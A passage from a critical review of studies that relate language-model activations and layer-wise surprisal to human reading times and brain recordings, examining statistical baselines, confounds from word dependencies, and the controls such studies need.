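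| 6 | 3 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 56.4 |

AIC measures fit with a penalty for each added variable, so a useless variable would worsen it by 1 on average. Barenholtz writes that the three-word fit at layer 6 consistently outperformed longer ones, but the seven-word result contradicts this. The 95,173 reading times also come from a few hundred word positions at most, and the effect shrank when the model included differences in difficulty between items that arose for unrelated reasons.

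In the other data set, Natural Stories, 181 people read ten narratives. They took about 4% longer on words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error than on words that were low on both measures, and 0.8% longer on words with low surprisal and high error. At 300 milliseconds per word, those differences are 12 and 2.4 milliseconds. In a regression with further controls, one standard deviation of extrapolation error added only about 0.1% to reading time. AIC improved by 2.5 with GPT-2 small, 67 with Pythia-160M and 13 with Pythia-410M.

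### The influence of the previous word

Barenholtz concludes that readers are sensitive to where their interpretation of a text has been heading over the last few words. To check that activations have such a heading, Barenholtz compared the slope of the fitted line with the activation's next movement. At layer 6, the absolute cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.44 and fell to 0.10 one word later. Two random vectors would give 0.029.

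That baseline is too low, because the slope, (x_{t−1} − x_{t−3})/2, and the next movement, x_t − x_{t−1}, both contain x_{t−1}. If the activations at different words were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.5 at the current word and about zero at the next. Taking the absolute value turns −0.5 into 0.5. The same calculation for a five-word fit gives 0.45, and Barenholtz found 0.39. The layer-6 results are therefore close to what activations with no heading would produce, with the path doubling back at each word instead of continuing. The sign of the cosine would show whether the path doubles back or continues.

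If the activations were unrelated, the extrapolation error would also depend more on the previous word than on the current one. The formula multiplies x_{t−1} by 4/3, so x_{t−1} would account for 53% of the average squared error and x_t for 30%. Readers often slow down one word late, and Barenholtz controlled for the previous word's reading time but not for its length, frequency or surprisal. Extrapolation error may therefore partly measure the previous word's delayed effect on reading time.

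An error in the data makes this harder to sort out. The maintainers of Natural Stories announced in May 2025 that the original release had shifted the self-paced reading times by one word (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026, *surprisal is Not a Theory*). Barenholtz does not say which release the study used.

A three-word measure could also reflect simple statistics about which words tend to occur together. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that models resembling n-gram models, which use only the last few words, fit reading times best. Barenholtz did not control for such statistics.

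### Choosing a layer and a model

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measure where in the network the prediction of a word takes shape. They use a tuned lens, a learned map that converts each layer's activation into next-token probabilities, to get the coming word's surprisal at every layer. Its resolution depth is the average depth at which this surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

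D = Σ v_i·|s_i − s_{i−1}| / Σ |s_i − s_{i−1}|,

where s_i is the surprisal after layer i and v_i is the midpoint of the step, from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. Here are two words with the same final surprisal in a four-layer model:

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved early | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Resolved late | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.84 |

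Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight English reading corpora totaling 81,957 words. People spent longer on late-resolved words, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that resolved early. The effect was tiny. Adding D improved the prediction of new reading times by 0.00026 nats per word, about 2% of the improvement from surprisal.

The controls were much stricter than Barenholtz's and included the length, frequency and surprisal of the two previous words, how predictable each word was from the one before it, and surprisal from the best single layer. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the gain, and untrained networks showed none. But the gain came from one corpus for GPT-2 and a different one for Pythia, and the estimated average gain for corpora in general was 0.07, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56. The average gain over shuffled layers, which add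 the same number of coefficients, was 0.23, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

The probabilities used to calculate resolution depth come from activations computed before the network processes the token, so resolution depth is not a prediction error. It does show that a single fixed layer is a poor place to measure the network's prediction, because at the middle of the network the prediction is nearly complete for some words and has barely begun for others.

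Layer numbers aren't comparable between models either. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M gave to words people had suggested as sentence endings. The models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. But when the researchers applied each model's own output map to earlier layers, GPT-2's probabilities changed sharply at the last layer, while Pythia's changed gradually. In Pythia's early layers, few of the top ten predictions were words. Some of this contrast may come from the method, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output scores, and Pythia uses separate ones. Still, similar surprisal doesn't guarantee that layer 6 does the same job in both models, so studies of remainders should report results for every layer.

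Which layer fits best also depends on the human measure. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which surprisal from shallow layers best fitted fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word. Deeper layers better fitted slower measures, including a brain response called the N400.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from whole activations instead of surprisal. In English, activations from early layers predicted early measures of reading time better than surprisal did, but surprisal often predicted total reading time as well or better. The pattern varied across the five languages they tested. They didn't subtract a prediction from the activations, so a match with human reading times isn't specific to remainders.

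*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports that 50 dimensions summarizing ordinary SAE features also improve the fit to reading times. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported log-likelihood gain for one eye-tracking measure was 24.7, and 50 useless predictors would produce a gain of about 25 on average.

Tsipidi and colleagues also tested "information value", which is closer to a prediction error than Barenholtz's straight line. They sampled 50 continuations from the model and averaged the distances between the activations of these continuations and the activation of the word that actually appeared. The predictor is the model's own output distribution.

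Whether a measure explains anything beyond surprisal depends on which model supplies the surprisal. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found that surprisal from larger models predicted two sets of brain scans less well, as others had found for reading times. Surprisal from a larger model can therefore leave more for another measure to explain. Conversely, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can produce a model whose surprisal accounts for readers' slowdown on garden-path sentences.

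### When the text does the predicting

Brain studies face a problem that also affects neural network activations. For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brain while people listened to a podcast. A linear regression on a word's vector predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They took this as evidence that the brain was predicting the word.

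But the regression could be using correlations between neighbouring words. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the vector for "Holmes" helps to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener predicts nothing. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the effect in magnetic recordings (MEG) from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then replaced the brain activity with fixed word vectors and with the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything.

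A word's vector predicted earlier word vectors and earlier sounds, and did so better when the word was easy to predict from its context. Researchers had treated this advantage for predictable words as a second sign of prediction in the brain. Even a random vector for each word was enough to predict earlier sounds. In another data set, which used computer-generated speech, neither the sounds nor the brain recordings showed the advantage for predictable words, as expected if it came from the stimulus.

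Subtracting what the previous word's vector predicts removed the linear relationship between the vectors, but the remainders still predicted earlier sounds. This can happen when the vectors are related nonlinearly. Suppose three equally common words have the vectors −1, 0 and 1, and the next word's vector is 1 after the first or third and 0 after the second. The linear regression has a slope of zero, so subtracting its prediction only shifts the next word's vector by a constant. If speakers say the first and third words loudly and the second quietly, the remainder at the next word still perfectly predicts how loud the previous word was.

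Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, removed the linear influence of eight previous words, and the early signal remained. They then took the regression that worked best about 300 milliseconds after a word began and applied it to earlier activity. It worked only for roughly the last 400 milliseconds before the word, so most of the early signal was not an early copy of the response to the word. This doesn't rule out prediction, since the brain might represent an expected word differently from one it has heard. A reviewer of the paper also questioned whether the corrections had removed the links between words that remain in the brain recordings.

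In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) agrees that such regressions can't establish a cause on their own and calls for experiments that can. Some researchers still interpret early activity as prediction, including those whose study is described in the Bernstein Network's *Language processing* (2026). They also found weaker brain responses to more probable words. Schönmann and colleagues don't dispute this kind of evidence, which is recorded after a word begins. They suggest that activity before a word would support prediction if the regression predicted that activity better than it predicted the stimulus itself, but it didn't in their recordings.

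### Applying the test to activation remainders

The same control would work for extrapolation error. One could compute the error from fixed word vectors for the same texts and see how well it predicts reading times. If it predicted them as well as the error from GPT-2's activations does, the effect would come from which words are next to each other. Barenholtz does not report this control or one using an untrained network, which would also be useful.

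Fitted predictors, such as those in the regression studies and TFA, would be compared with the same kind of predictor trained on fixed word vectors. If that predictor explained as much variance in those vectors, the split between predicted and unexplained components would mostly reflect regularities of the language. Shuffled text, which Luo and colleagues used with SAE features, is less useful here because the reading times were measured on the original texts.

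Subtracting a linear prediction from activations doesn't remove this confound, and it didn't for word vectors either. The remainder at one word can still contain enough information to identify the previous word, so it can predict a slowdown that the previous word caused. Tests on reading times therefore need controls for the preceding words, like those Riccio and Maturo used.

Even with all these controls, a match with human data would not show that a network computes a prediction error. The remainder and the reader's response may both depend on the same feature of the text, such as the start of a new phrase. Barenholtz found that words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error included many connectives, such as "and" and "that". Riccio and Maturo found similar words among those that resolve late. Barenholtz also doesn't think the language model uses the trajectory in its own processing.

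Barenholtz proposes an experiment with sentences that match in surprisal but differ in extrapolation error. This would be a better test of whether readers respond to the error, but finding out whether the network uses it would still require steering.
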